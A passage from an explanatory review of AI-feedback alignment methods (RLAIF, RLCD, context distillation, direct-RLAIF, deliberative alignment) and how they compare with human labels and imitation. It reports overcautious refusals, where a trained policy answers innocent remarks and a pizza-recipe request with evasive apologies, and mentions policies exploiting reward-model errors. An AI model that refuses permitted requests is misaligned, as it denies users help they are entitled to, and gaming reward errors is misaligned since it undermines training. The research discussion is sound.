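Yang and colleagues' RLAIF is only one part of Constitutional AI. It leaves out the critique-and-revision stage, the human helpfulness labels and the helpful assistant that wrote the first drafts, and goes straight from a pretrained LLaMA-7B to labeling and PPO. Bai and colleagues also trained a larger model, with 52 billion parameters, for longer. Yang and colleagues stopped PPO after at most 80 steps of 512 answers, about 41,000 in total, whereas the reinforcement learning in Constitutional AI used about 1.28 million prompts.

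Yang and colleagues reply that Anthropic's code and models were not public. They rebuilt the method in AlpacaFarm, an open codebase for experiments with preference training, and copied Anthropic's harmlessness scoring prompts exactly. This is a good defense of the labeling step, but not of the stages around it. Bai and colleagues found that the supervised stage alone made a pretrained model more helpful and more harmless, and that reinforcement learning then made it much more harmless still.

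Adding the missing stages to RLAIF but not to RLCD and context distillation would have made the experiment less fair. A test that is both faithful and fair would give every method the same revised starting model and the same human helpfulness labels. Yang and colleagues came slightly closer to this when they gave RLCD and RLAIF 20% human labels, and RLCD's lead shrank.

The main experiment gave the RLAIF labeler no worked examples, to match RLCD, although Anthropic had published the ones it used. This omission clearly affected the results. When Yang and colleagues added the examples with LLaMA-7B as the labeler, GPT-4 still preferred RLCD on harmlessness in 80.2% of comparisons. With LLaMA-30B, the order reversed, and GPT-4 preferred RLAIF in 57.9%. Yang and colleagues call this test somewhat unfair to RLCD, which had no examples.

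The RLAIF policy's win came with a loss in helpfulness, where GPT-4 preferred RLCD 56.9% of the time on the same prompts. Its answers had come to follow one polite formula. When a user mentioned having just flown from Los Angeles to Atlanta, it replied that it was sorry, wasn't sure how it could help and would like to ask some questions. Yang and colleagues suspect that the worked examples, which deal only with harmlessness, outweighed the principles that mention helpfulness. They suggest that preventing this may require training explicitly for helpfulness as well, as Bai and colleagues did. If so, harmlessness labeling is usable partly because of human helpfulness labels, which the baseline lacked.

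### Matching the prompts and the tuning

Yang and colleagues based RLCD's harmlessness phrases on RLAIF's principles, which they left as Anthropic had written them. They adjusted the phrases after preliminary runs. This need not have favored RLCD, because they removed mentions of politeness to make the comparison with RLAIF fairer. Still, only RLCD's harmlessness wording benefited from trial runs.

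Context distillation uses the same positive prompt as RLCD, but that prompt may not suit both methods equally well. Context distillation depends directly on the quality of the answers the prompt produces, while RLCD needs only a contrast between two prompts. A short phrase in parentheses therefore probably suits RLCD better than context distillation, whose inventors used a far longer prompt. A fair test could let each method use the best prompt its developers can write with the same effort.

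Liu and colleagues matched the instructions less closely. They print a positive harmlessness prompt for a "law-abiding, ethical, inoffensive response" and a negative one for an "illegal, unethical, toxic response". Their RLAIF labeler had to choose the most helpful, honest and harmless answer. On the two safety datasets, the labeler therefore had to weigh safety against helpfulness, while the contrasting prompts covered only safety. This difference may explain some of RLAIF's poor harmlessness scores.

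Yang and colleagues tuned RLCD and RLAIF over the same 24 combinations of six KL penalties, from 0.001 to 0.032, and four training lengths. On story outlines, they fixed the length at 20 steps because both methods deteriorated early. For each method, they kept the settings that produced the highest average reward on responses to 1,000 validation prompts. They scored these responses with the method's own preference model because they did not want to assume access to a stronger one.

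Both methods choose their settings by picking the trained policy that scores highest with their own preference model, so the choice is only as reliable as that model. RLAIF's 7B harmlessness model agreed with people less often than chance, so the policy with the highest score may be the one that best learned the labeler's mistakes. RLCD's model was barely better than chance. If an outside judge had chosen the settings for both methods, bad labels could still have harmed RLAIF's training, but not the choice among its trained policies.

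Yang and colleagues trained context distillation with AlpacaFarm's default SFT settings, without a comparable search. SFT may need less tuning than PPO, but 24 attempts against one is a large difference when the human harmlessness scores are as close as 4.51 and 4.49.

### Contrast or algorithm

RLCD's lead over context distillation could come from the bad answers it learns from or from its use of preference optimization (a preference model and PPO, or DPO) instead of SFT. Yang and colleagues expected both to help, and cited earlier findings that reinforcement learning with a preference model can substantially improve on SFT alone. Bai and colleagues similarly found that reinforcement learning improved their models much more than context distillation did, so they dropped the context distillation step they had used before reinforcement learning in earlier assistants.

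Separating the two causes requires four experiments, and Yang and colleagues ran three of them. The table shows these three, with the share of comparisons judged by GPT-4 that RLCD won when LLaMA-7B generated the data.

| Answers in the training data | SFT | Preference optimization |
|---|---|---|
| From the positive prompt only | Context distillation: RLCD won 69.7% on harmlessness and 89.5% on helpfulness | RLAIF with the positive prompt: RLCD won 81.2% on harmlessness and 89.9% on helpfulness |
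| From both prompts | Not tested | RLCD |

The top row shows what preference optimization adds when all the answers come from the positive prompt. It seems to have made the model less harmless, since RLCD beat this version of RLAIF more easily than it beat a model trained simply to imitate the same kind of answers. On helpfulness it made almost no difference. PPO therefore doesn't guarantee an advantage over SFT. But PPO might still explain much of RLCD's lead, because LLaMA-7B's labels were so bad that PPO had little chance to help RLAIF.

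Filling the empty cell would settle more, and a researcher could do so by fine-tuning a model on both kinds of answers, marking each with a keyword for good or bad, and using the good keyword at test time. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work that used opposing keywords in this way, though with human preference data. If such a policy matched RLCD, RLCD's advantage over context distillation would come from the bad answers. If it did no better than context distillation, the advantage would come from PPO, or from PPO and the bad answers in combination.

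Yang and colleagues also tested whether small fixes would improve RLAIF. The figures again show the share of GPT-4 comparisons that RLCD won, all using LLaMA-7B data.

| Version of RLAIF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness on harmlessness prompts | Helpfulness | Story outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.8% | 71.0% | 85.4% | 78.5% |
| Both answers from the positive prompt | 81.2% | 70.7% | 89.9% | 81.0% |
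| Labels rounded to 0 and 1 | 85.3% | 72.7% | 87.5% | 71.3% |
| Worked examples for the labeler | 80.2% | 62.9% | Not tested | Not tested |

None of the changes nearly closes the gap. The largest gains were about eight points on helpfulness, from worked examples, and seven on story outlines, from rounding the labels. Rounding made little difference on harmlessness, unlike in Constitutional AI, probably because LLaMA-7B's fractional labels held little information to lose.

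### What the DLMA ablations add

Liu and colleagues also tested a version of DLMA that uses PPO instead of DPO. This version, the one with a single prompt and the one without the score all used Llama 2 7B and the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, as did one of the main comparisons, so their results against the full version of DLMA can be compared. The full version's lead below is its wins minus its losses according to GPT-4, so a smaller lead means the other method did better.

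| Rival | Answers from | Training | DLMA's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLMA without the score | Opposite prompts | DPO | 13 points |
| RLCD | Opposite prompts | PPO | 18 points |
| DLMA with PPO | Opposite prompts | PPO | 27 points |
| Context distillation | Positive prompt | SFT | 27 points |
| DLMA with a single prompt | One prompt, used twice | DPO | 29 points |
| RLAIF | One prompt, used twice | PPO | 48 points |

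The single-prompt version kept some contrast, because Liu and colleagues still scored its answers by their probabilities under the two opposite prompts. This version and RLAIF both took their answers from one prompt, but this version came much closer to DLMA. The difference could come from its source of labels, its use of DPO, or both.

The effect of the algorithm is harder to determine. RLCD and the PPO version of DLMA both apply PPO to answers from opposite prompts, yet their results are nine points apart. PPO can't use DLMA's pairwise score directly, so switching to PPO probably also changed how training used the score. The five-point gap between RLCD and the unscored DPO version is weak evidence for DPO, because there is an unexplained nine-point gap between two such similar PPO methods.

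The text accompanying these results also lists the last two ablations in the opposite order from the table, which would swap the leads of 13 and 27 points. The table is probably right, since it gives full wins, losses and ties for each version. There may be no generally best algorithm. When Liu and colleagues trained on human-labeled pairs, DLMA led the PPO policy by 2 points and the DPO policy by 11.

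### Context distillation on the policy's own answers

PPO trains the policy on its own answers, while ordinary SFT trains it to copy a teacher's and so gives it no practice at continuing from its own mistakes. Newer versions of context distillation remove this difference without adding preference pairs.

In the on-policy context distillation of Ye and colleagues, the student answers a prompt x without the instruction C. The teacher then receives the instruction, the prompt and the student's answer, and computes the probability of every possible next token at each position. Training lowers

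loss = average over positions of KL( P_θ(next token | x, answer so far) || P_T(next token | C, x, answer so far) )

where P_θ is the student and P_T the teacher. The student's probabilities now come first in the divergence, the reverse of the original method. In the earlier example about Joe, the teacher gave 60% to "I'm" and 10% to "What", while the student gave 20% and 50%. The original divergence was about 0.50. The reversed one is 0.2 × log(0.2/0.6) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.59, and its large positive term comes from "What", the word the student overuses. The student thus learns mainly to stop doing what the teacher would rarely do, and it can ignore some of the teacher's less likely answers.

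Ye and colleagues distilled instructions for answering medical questions and for recognizing offensive text into three models. On-policy context distillation beat ordinary context distillation in five of the six cases, by 1.1 to 5.3 percentage points. It also did less damage to other skills. After they distilled the instruction about offensive text into a 3-billion-parameter model, the model's medical accuracy was about 4 points higher with the on-policy method than with the ordinary one.

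On-policy context distillation changes both whose answers the student learns from and the direction of the divergence, so the comparison can't show which change caused the difference. RLCD's comparison has much the same problem. Ye and colleagues also averaged the three checkpoints (saved copies of a model during training) that did best on the test questions, which makes the trained models look better than if the checkpoints had been chosen in advance. Their safety task has yes-or-no answers, and they compared the method with ordinary context distillation rather than RLAIF or RLCD. Even so, their results suggest that the 2023 and 2024 experiments used a weaker form of context distillation than is now available.

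One weakness of on-policy distillation is that putting the instruction back into the prompt after training can lower accuracy. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found this in 8 of 14 combinations of model and task, although a model that has absorbed an instruction should do no worse when given it again. In the worst medical case, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answered 74.8% of questions correctly without the instruction and 65.3% with it. Before training, the same instruction had raised its accuracy from 60.0% to 73.2%.

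The cause lies in the loss, which trains the student only on prompts without the instruction and leaves its behavior with the instruction free to drift. Wang and colleagues add a second term:

extra loss = β × KL( P_θ(y | x), held fixed || P_θ(y | x, C) )

This makes the answers with the instruction more like the answers without it. In the medical example, the share of correct answers that became wrong when the instruction was added fell from 15.7% to 1.6%. The share fell in 12 of the 14 combinations, and the average drop across all 14 was 7.2 percentage points. The remedy can reduce performance where the instruction is still useful. In one navigation game, the win rate with the instruction dropped from 86.5% to 70.1%. Wang and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the smaller changes may be due to chance.

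A distilled policy's score can depend on whether the safety rules are in the prompt at test time, and a developer may well keep them there after the model has learned them. Other differences in set-up can affect scores far more than the choice of method does. Wang and colleagues used the same offensive-text datasets as Ye and colleagues but optimized their own instructions and averaged the final three checkpoints rather than the best. With the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model, on-policy distillation reached 73.8% accuracy in Wang and colleagues' experiment and 83.1% in the earlier one by Ye and colleagues. Before training, and without any instruction, accuracy was 60.8% and 30.7% respectively.

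### Direct-RLAIF and deliberative alignment

The standard RLAIF recipe has changed as well. In direct-RLAIF, Lee and colleagues drop the preference model, whose scores become less reliable as the policy changes. The labeler reads each new answer during training and rates it from 1 to 10. The reward uses its probabilities for all ten ratings:

score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

A labeler that assigns 20% probability to a rating of 6, 50% to 7 and 30% to 8 produces a score of 7.1. Lee and colleagues then rescale the score to between −1 and 1.

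People preferred direct-RLAIF to the SFT starting model in 74% of comparisons on summaries and 66% on helpful dialogue. Ordinary RLAIF with a labeler of the same size was preferred to the SFT model in 68% of comparisons on summaries. People chose direct-RLAIF over ordinary RLAIF 60% of the time. In the dialogue experiment, the labeler and the starting policy were the same model, so the policy improved without help from a stronger model.

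Both summary experiments used the same labeler and the same starting policy, and only the reward function differed. The result therefore shows how much the method of turning feedback into a reward can matter when the source of feedback stays the same. Direct-RLAIF both removes the preference model and asks the labeler for a rating instead of a choice between two answers, so the result doesn't show which change was responsible. Lee and colleagues didn't test direct-RLAIF on harmlessness, where a weak labeler's ratings could be as misleading as its choices.

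Deliberative alignment, a method for models that reason before they answer, combines distillation and reinforcement learning. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), the method's developers gave a reasoning model safety categories with written specifications and collected the reasoning it produced. They then trained a policy on this material with SFT, followed by reinforcement learning. The SFT stage resembles context distillation, except that the policy learns to reason about the rules as well as to give the answers they lead to.

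The survey reports that the method outperformed earlier ones, but that result is for the full method. To separate the effects of its stages, researchers would have to train one policy without the distillation stage and another without the reinforcement learning. The teacher's strength can also affect the result. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), a stronger reasoning model supplies the reasoning for a weaker policy, and larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers on the training prompts. A policy could therefore become safer because of the specifications, the reinforcement learning or a better teacher.

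### Which gaps belong to the feedback source

With LLaMA-7B data, RLCD's lead over RLAIF comes from the feedback. RLCD also easily beat RLCD-Rescore, which differed only in its labels, and rounding, better prompts and worked examples all failed to fix the RLAIF labels. These results support the narrow conclusion that opposite prompts are a much better source of feedback than a very weak labeler.

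With LLaMA-30B data, changing only the labels made little difference to harmlessness, and giving the labeler worked examples put RLAIF ahead of RLCD. RLCD's harmlessness lead in the main experiment therefore depends on which version of RLAIF it is compared with.

RLCD's lead over context distillation can't be attributed to feedback alone at either model size. It could also come from the bad answers, PPO, the larger hyperparameter search or a prompt better suited to RLCD. The large helpfulness gap probably reflects a real difference between the two complete methods, but its cause is unknown.

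RLAIF's poor harmlessness results in Liu and colleagues' experiment are easier to interpret. RLAIF had the advantage of preference optimization and still did much worse than context distillation, which used only SFT. Unless PPO did damage, the labels must have caused the poor results, either because Llama 2 was a poor labeler or because the labeling instruction mixed safety with helpfulness.

Lee and colleagues ran the cleanest test of a labeler by replacing their largest labeler with one the size of the policy and keeping the rest of the setup the same. On summaries, the win rate against the SFT model fell only from 71% to 68%, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.07), even though the smaller labeler had agreed with people's choices about 15 percentage points less often. In a separate test, two policies differed only in how well their labels agreed with people, and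 the one with the better labels won significantly more often. Better feedback can improve a policy, but a large difference in label accuracy may lead to only a small difference in win rate.

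## Comparison with human labels and with imitation of a stronger model

RLCD's wins over RLAIF and context distillation matter little to a developer who could get a better policy from human labels or by training the model to imitate a much stronger one. Yang and colleagues do not report a policy trained only on human labels, and the strongest model they imitated was LLaMA-30B.

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, DLMA only slightly outperformed a PPO policy trained on human-labeled pairs, but it clearly outperformed RLCD, context distillation and RLAIF. Human labels would therefore probably have beaten all three methods in a direct comparison. The feedback in that experiment came from models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, and AI labels do much better when they come from a stronger model.

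### RLAIF and RLHF on the same answers

The most direct comparison of AI and human labels comes from Lee and colleagues. They used pairs of answers that people had already compared: about 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, and more than 40,000 pairs each for helpfulness and harmlessness from the HH dataset. They trained the RLHF reward model on the human choices. For RLAIF, they had the large version of PaLM 2 label the same pairs and trained a second reward model on those labels. They built the reward models and policies from the extra-small version of PaLM 2 and trained the policies with REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO.

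Because the answers are the same, this design changes little besides the source of the labels. One other small difference is that the two reward models for summaries started from different versions of the small model. Each used the version that gave it the higher accuracy.

The team gave the labeler every pair in both orders and averaged the two results. The labeler generated reasoning before choosing in the summary and helpfulness tasks, and was given two worked examples in the harmlessness task. Human raters then ranked the trained policies' answers in the summary and helpfulness tasks, and marked each answer in the harmlessness task as harmless or harmful. They covered about 2,000 prompts in total, with three raters per prompt.

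| Measure | RLAIF | RLHF | RLAIF against RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: wins against the SFT model | 71% | 73% | 50% |
| Helpful dialogue: wins against the SFT model | 63% | 64% | 52% |
| Harmless dialogue: share of harmless answers | 88% | 76% | Not ranked |

The differences between RLAIF and RLHF on summaries and helpfulness are not statistically significant. This doesn't prove the methods are equal, but any difference is probably small. Correcting for answer length doesn't change the overall conclusion.

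RLAIF did clearly better on harmlessness. Its policy gave harmful answers 12% of the time, compared with 24% for the RLHF policy and 36% for the SFT model. Lee and colleagues don't explain this result. One likely reason is the quality of the human labels, which Anthropic's own researchers often disagreed with. A capable model that applies one instruction to every pair may be more consistent than a group of workers with little guidance.

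The reward models trained on human labels still predicted human choices better than those trained on AI labels. They agreed with people on 79.3% of new summary pairs versus 74.2%, with similar comparisons for helpfulness (76.0% versus 67.8%) and harmlessness (72.1% versus 69.7%). Lee and colleagues point out that this is expected, because the test labels came from the same source as the human training labels. A reward model can gain accuracy by learning the habits of a particular group of workers, which won't necessarily lead raters to prefer the finished policy.

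In another test on summaries, choosing the labeler by reward model accuracy would have led to the worse policy. Labels from a simple prompt produced a reward model that was 77.9% accurate, while labels from a detailed prompt with reasoning produced one that was 74.2% accurate. Yet people preferred the policy trained with the second reward model 59% of the time.

PaLM 2 Large was also a far better labeler than LLaMA-7B. It agreed with people on 78% of summary pairs, slightly above earlier estimates of agreement between human annotators (73% to 77%). This comparison somewhat favors the model, because Lee and colleagues kept only pairs on which the annotators were highly confident. On harmlessness, PaLM 2 Large matched the crowdworkers about 72% of the time, whereas LLaMA-7B's preference model did worse than chance.

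On summaries, RLAIF worked almost as well with a labeler as small as the policy as it did with a larger one. This is surprising because the small labeler chose the same *position* in 56% of pairs after the answers were swapped, compared with 18% for the large one. Averaging over both orders probably limited the damage by turning many of these choices into near-ties instead of confident mistakes. The experiment isn't strictly self-improvement, because the labeler had been trained to follow instructions in general and the policy only to summarize.

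Lee and colleagues read the summaries and found that those from RLHF sometimes contained plausible but invented details, such as the age of the post's author, where those from RLAIF did not. The RLAIF summaries were sometimes less fluent, with run-on sentences. These differences may just be impressions, because a blind rating of 70 examples showed no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence.

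The evidence that AI feedback matches human feedback is fairly old. In their 2026 review, Liu, Shi and Sun still cite Lee and colleagues on how close the two can get. Newer labelers are much stronger than PaLM 2, which should favor RLAIF, but better instructions and more careful annotators could also improve on the human labels in the HH dataset.

### Constitutional AI and its human-feedback baseline

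*Constitutional AI* also compared the two kinds of feedback, though less cleanly. Bai and colleagues trained one assistant with human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another with human labels for helpfulness but AI labels for harmlessness. Crowdworkers talked with two models at a time and chose the better reply at each turn. The team collected 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness across 24 saved versions of the models, and converted them to Elo scores.

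At 52 billion parameters, the assistants trained with AI feedback were significantly more harmless than the one trained with human feedback. They were also less harmful at a given level of helpfulness, so the gain did not come only from being less helpful. When the AI labeler reasoned step by step, the resulting assistant was slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

The two assistants were trained with the same reinforcement learning prompts and settings but from different starting points. The AI-feedback assistant started from the model that had learned from revised answers, while the human-feedback assistant started from a pretrained model. The revised-answer model alone was more harmful than the finished human-feedback assistant, so the AI feedback must have contributed to the final lead in harmlessness. But a better starting point may have helped too.

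The human labels were also at a disadvantage because they were collected earlier, under instructions that tended to reward evasive answers, while the raters in the new test were told to prefer answers that explained their objections. A model could apply a new set of principles immediately, which is a practical advantage of AI feedback. But the comparison doesn't show that a model judges harm better than people would with the same updated instructions.

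### What a label costs

Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67. The AI figure assumes that GPT-4, at 2023 prices, reads 830 tokens and writes 61 for each order of the answers:

2 × (830 × $0.03 + 61 × $0.06) / 1,000 ≈ $0.06

The human figure is based on Google's annotation price of about $0.11 per 50 words and an average example length of 304 words. At these rates, labeling all 92,000 summary pairs would cost about $5,500 with a model and $62,000 with people. The estimate excludes the cost of training annotators or hiring experts.

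Large datasets can still be expensive to label with a model. Geng and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o's labels for the Tülu 3 preference data cost about $10,000 for 271,000 prompts, or roughly 4 cents per prompt.

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) gives more recent prices for a different task, labeling TikTok comments as hate speech. Human labels cost $316, while the same number of labels from a GPT model cost $4. Three of four text classifiers did better when trained on 25,000 GPT labels, which cost $29, than on the human labels. One classifier's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, rose from 0.726 to 0.771. Labels from a Qwen model, however, led to lower scores than human labels for all four classifiers. These results may not apply to preference labels, because choosing between two answers differs from classifying one comment, and a reward model may react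 differently to labeling errors.

### Mixing human and AI labels

Lee and colleagues saw no benefit from combining AI labels, which are cheap, with human labels, which anchor the training to what people want. They trained a reward model for summaries on both, and the resulting policy won 71% of comparisons against the SFT model, compared with 74% for the policy trained on human labels alone. The difference was not significant, and raters had no clear preference when they compared the two policies directly.

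This experiment already had plenty of human labels, so the AI labels could add little. Lee and colleagues suggest two other arrangements they did not test. A developer could use RLAIF as a first stage and then collect human labels on the improved policy's answers, or add far more AI labels than human ones.

Yang and colleagues tested the opposite case by mixing 20% human labels into LLaMA-7B's data, which greatly reduced RLCD's lead over RLAIF. GPT-4 still preferred RLCD on both tasks, including in 59.4% of comparisons of helpfulness on the harmlessness prompts, so RLCD's data supplemented the human labels better than RLAIF's did. But without a policy trained on the human labels alone, the results don't show how much either kind of AI data added, or whether it added anything.

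The choice of *which* pairs people label can also matter. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, send selected pairs to people and leave the rest to a model, an approach they take from Miranda and colleagues (2025). Their aim is to train one policy for people with different preferences, some of whom the AI labeler understands less well than others. For each pair, they estimate the squared error of the AI label:

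expected error = μ × (1 − p)² + (1 − μ) × p²

Here p is the labeler's probability that a person prefers the first answer, and μ is the average probability from three other models. If the labeler gives 90% and the others average 30%, the expected error is 0.57. If the labeler gives 50%, the expected error is 0.25 whatever the others give. The method therefore gives higher priority to confident labels that conflict with the other models' average than to uncertain labels. It then adds weight for people whose preferences the labels have represented poorly so far, and for any group the developer wants to prioritize.

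With human labels for 20% of the pairs, Ding and colleagues recovered 75% to 86% of the gap between training only on AI labels and training only on correct labels. At the same budget, their method beat random selection and a version that chose the pairs the labeler was least certain about. However, the human labels came from synthetic people, and the gap measures how well the trained policy predicted their preferences, not the quality of its answers. The selection also relied on models such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash to check a 4-billion-parameter labeler. A developer with access to those models could use them as labelers instead, which might leave fewer mistakes for people to correct.

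Human labels can also serve as examples for AI labelers. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the labeling models use the same guidelines as the human annotators, and each prompt includes up to eight similar pairs with human-verified labels, so one human label can influence many AI labels. The worked examples that improved LLaMA-30B's labeling were similar, but here the examples vary with the pair being labeled.

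### Imitating a stronger model

A developer who can use a strong model to label answers can usually also use it to write them. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) compared these two uses in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. They argue that many reported gains from RLAIF come from experiments in which the policy first imitated answers from GPT-3.5, and then GPT-4, a much stronger model, labeled its preference pairs. Any improvement could therefore come from the stronger model instead of from the preference training.

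One experiment compared imitation with RLAIF on the same prompts, about 46,000 single-turn requests from ShareGPT. One set of policies imitated GPT-4's answers to all of them. For RLAIF, the policy imitated GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then learned from GPT-4's preferences on the other 90% through DPO. In a test with Llama 7B, imitating answers to all the prompts improved the model only slightly more than imitating answers to 10% of them, so the small first stage did not seriously disadvantage RLAIF.

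Several experimental choices favored RLAIF. Each preference pair contained one answer from the teacher and one from the policy, because this worked better than two answers from the policy. The final test was AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a policy's answers to those of an older GPT-3 model on 805 requests. GPT-4 was both the labeler and the judge, and it followed the same instructions in both roles, so RLAIF trained the policy directly for the preferences that determined its score.

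RLAIF improved most policies substantially over imitation of GPT-3.5, often by more than 10 percentage points. But imitation of GPT-4 alone matched or beat RLAIF for every base model, including models from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek families. When GPT-4 was both teacher and labeler, the preference stage added little or nothing. Repeating the test with Claude in place of GPT-4 gave similar results.

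### Why imitation can win

Sharma and colleagues illustrate one explanation with a bandit problem, a simple setting in which a policy chooses among a fixed set of actions and gets a reward for each. There are 100 actions ranked by reward. The teacher's choices center on the 80th percentile and the student's on the 40th. The SFT policy learns from 500,000 of the teacher's choices, and the RLAIF policy learns from 500,000 correctly labeled pairs of the student's own choices. RLAIF's best policy is

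π(action) ∝ π_student(action) × exp(reward / β), with β = 0.1

The student's original probabilities limit how much this can change its answers. If an excellent answer has a reward 0.4 higher than a typical one, its odds relative to the typical one rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. A student that originally gave the excellent answer once for every 100,000 typical ones would still give it only about once for every 1,800. The preference data would also contain very few such answers, so the reward model would have little basis for scoring them. A smaller β would allow larger changes, but in practice it also lets the policy exploit errors in the reward model.

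The SFT policy earned a higher average reward in this example because it copied good actions that the student rarely tried. RLAIF improved the student but left it well below the teacher. RLAIF could earn the higher reward if the student already produced some answers better than the teacher's, since it could then find and reinforce them. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) similarly states that preference training on fixed data often reweights behavior already available to the model, but can add new behavior when the preferred answers come from a much stronger model.

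But the bandit example doesn't fit all of the results. The preference stage still added little when GPT-4 was both teacher and labeler, even though every preference pair contained a GPT-4 answer and the data therefore had plenty of excellent answers to reinforce.

Sharma and colleagues therefore also consider whether some base models are bad at learning from preferences. Llama 7B had improved much less from GPT-4's feedback than other models, perhaps because its poor answers made uninformative pairs. To test this, they swapped the preference data of Llama 7B and Mistral 7B. The table shows the policies' win rates on AlpacaEval.

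| Policy | Trained on pairs from Llama 7B | Trained on pairs from Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Using a different policy model changed the result by 23.5 points, compared with only 2.6 points for using a different source of answers in the training pairs. A ranking of feedback methods on one base model, such as LLaMA-7B, may therefore not hold on another.

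The evidence for imitation is also limited. The experiment's only test was AlpacaEval, which uses a model as judge. DPO trained the policy on a fixed set of pairs, whereas PPO would have given it feedback on new answers as it improved. The experiment also didn't test harmlessness. Imitating a stronger model's refusals might work well, but a policy that copies only good replies gets no examples of harmful replies to avoid.

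Sharma and colleagues also warn against applying the result to human feedback. People find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an excellent one, so their preferences can set a higher standard than the answers they write. For a model, choosing can take more compute than writing, because it has to read the request and both answers first.

Yang and colleagues' experiment gives a rough check on how far the finding extends, because it used LLaMA-30B as both the teacher in context distillation and the labeler in RLAIF. Context distillation scored slightly higher than RLAIF on harmlessness according to a held-out reward model (1.07 to 0.98), but RLAIF was probably more helpful. LLaMA-30B was a poor teacher compared with GPT-4, since it was only a pretrained model with a short instruction. A model that can't write good answers is unsuitable for imitation, but it can still work for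 preference training if it recognizes the better of two answers.

Newer experiments support this. Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of answers from weaker models. SFT on the better answer in each pair lowered its average score from 63.9 to 56.1, but DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports the same pattern with answers from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Two 8-billion-parameter models got worse at answering questions when trained to imitate these answers, but improved when trained to prefer them to a smaller model's answers. Both methods used the same training settings, which may not suit them equally well.

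A toy experiment by Geng and colleagues shows why the methods differ. They tried to increase the number of bold headings a model wrote, which averaged 5.9 per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, because the model moved toward its examples. DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two raised it to 81.1, because the model learned that more headings are better. Preference training can therefore take a policy beyond its data, but it can also overshoot. If the preferred answers in harmlessness training are slightly more cautious than the rejected ones, the policy could become much more cautious than any of them.

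A newer result seems to contradict Sharma and colleagues. Geng and colleagues found that DPO with preferred answers from a 3-billion-parameter model improved Tülu 3 more than SFT on answers from a 72-billion-parameter model. But Tülu 3 had already learned from human-written and GPT-4o answers, and they note that this may have reduced the benefit of further imitation. The studies suggest that a developer should imitate strong answers until that stops helping, then use preferences. Sharma and colleagues found only a small benefit from preferences after imitation of GPT-4, so the second step doesn't always help much.

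### When no stronger teacher exists

Developers of the strongest models have no stronger model for theirs to imitate. Bai and colleagues originally intended RLAIF to help supervise AI that may reach or exceed human abilities, rather than to replace imitation of a stronger model. A model that has only itself to learn from can't be expected to improve by imitating its ordinary answers. When Geng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on its own answers, its average score fell from 63.9 to 62.7.

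Context distillation avoids this problem by giving the teacher a better prompt, while RLAIF depends on the model's judgment. *Position* (2026) states that this kind of self-improvement requires good behavior to be easier to verify than to generate. PaLM 2 met this condition on helpful dialogue, where direct-RLAIF worked without a stronger labeler, but LLaMA-7B did not meet it. Contrastive prompts are the more promising source of feedback for a model like LLaMA-7B.

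*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) studied revision during a conversation rather than during training. A student model attempted a problem, received written feedback if it was wrong, and tried again. Much of the improvement came from having another attempt. The student's own feedback added little beyond that, while feedback from the best outside teachers added a good deal. Even so, the student's ability to use feedback explained more of the variation in results than the choice of teacher did. Similarly, when Sharma and colleagues swapped Llama's and Mistral's preference pairs, the base model mattered more than the preference data.

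## What harmlessness and helpfulness tests measure

An assistant that answers every message with "I can't help with that" is harmless but useless, and how well it would do in a comparison depends on what the researchers measure. It would easily meet Yang and colleagues' harmlessness standard, but they also wanted answers to stay relevant and not turn into pleasantries such as "Sorry".

Meta rated safety and helpfulness on a single scale when it tested the chat version of Llama 2. According to *Llama 2* (2023), raters gave an answer 1 or 2 points if it was unsafe, 3 if it was safe but unhelpful, and 5 if it was safe and very helpful.

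| Measure | Likely result for "I can't help with that" |
|---|---|
| Harmlessness choice, Yang and colleagues | Beats any offensive or unethical answer |
| Helpfulness choice on the same prompts, Yang and colleagues | Loses to almost any relevant answer |
| Cost model, Liu and colleagues | Good, since the text contains nothing harmful |
| GPT-4's score from 1 to 10, Liu and colleagues | Credit for harmlessness, little for helpfulness or detail |
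| Harmlessness choice in *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues | Beats a harmful answer, loses to a harmless one that explains itself |
| Harmless rate, Lee and colleagues | Full marks |
| Five-point scale, *Llama 2* | 3 points, and no violation |

Falcon, an open model that Meta tested for comparison, came fairly close to this extreme. It typically answered in a sentence or two, which left little room for anything unsafe. Falcon and the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model had similar violation rates (3.88% and 4.45%), but Falcon's average rating was much lower because many of its answers got 3 points.

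### How policies become harmless and useless

The side experiments by Yang and colleagues show how training can push a policy toward empty answers. RLAIF with LLaMA-30B as the labeler and worked examples beat RLCD on harmlessness but lost on helpfulness. Four of the five answers they print from this RLAIF policy are versions of the same apology. Three of these respond to requests for Eminem's private phone number, for bolt cutters to break into a storage shed and for insults about Filipinos, and one responds to the innocent remark about a flight to Atlanta. In the fifth answer, to a user who asks how to make deep-dish pizza, the policy says only that it knows how but would need a lot of time. A judge of harmlessness has no reason to object to any of these answers, so the problem shows up only in the helpfulness comparison.

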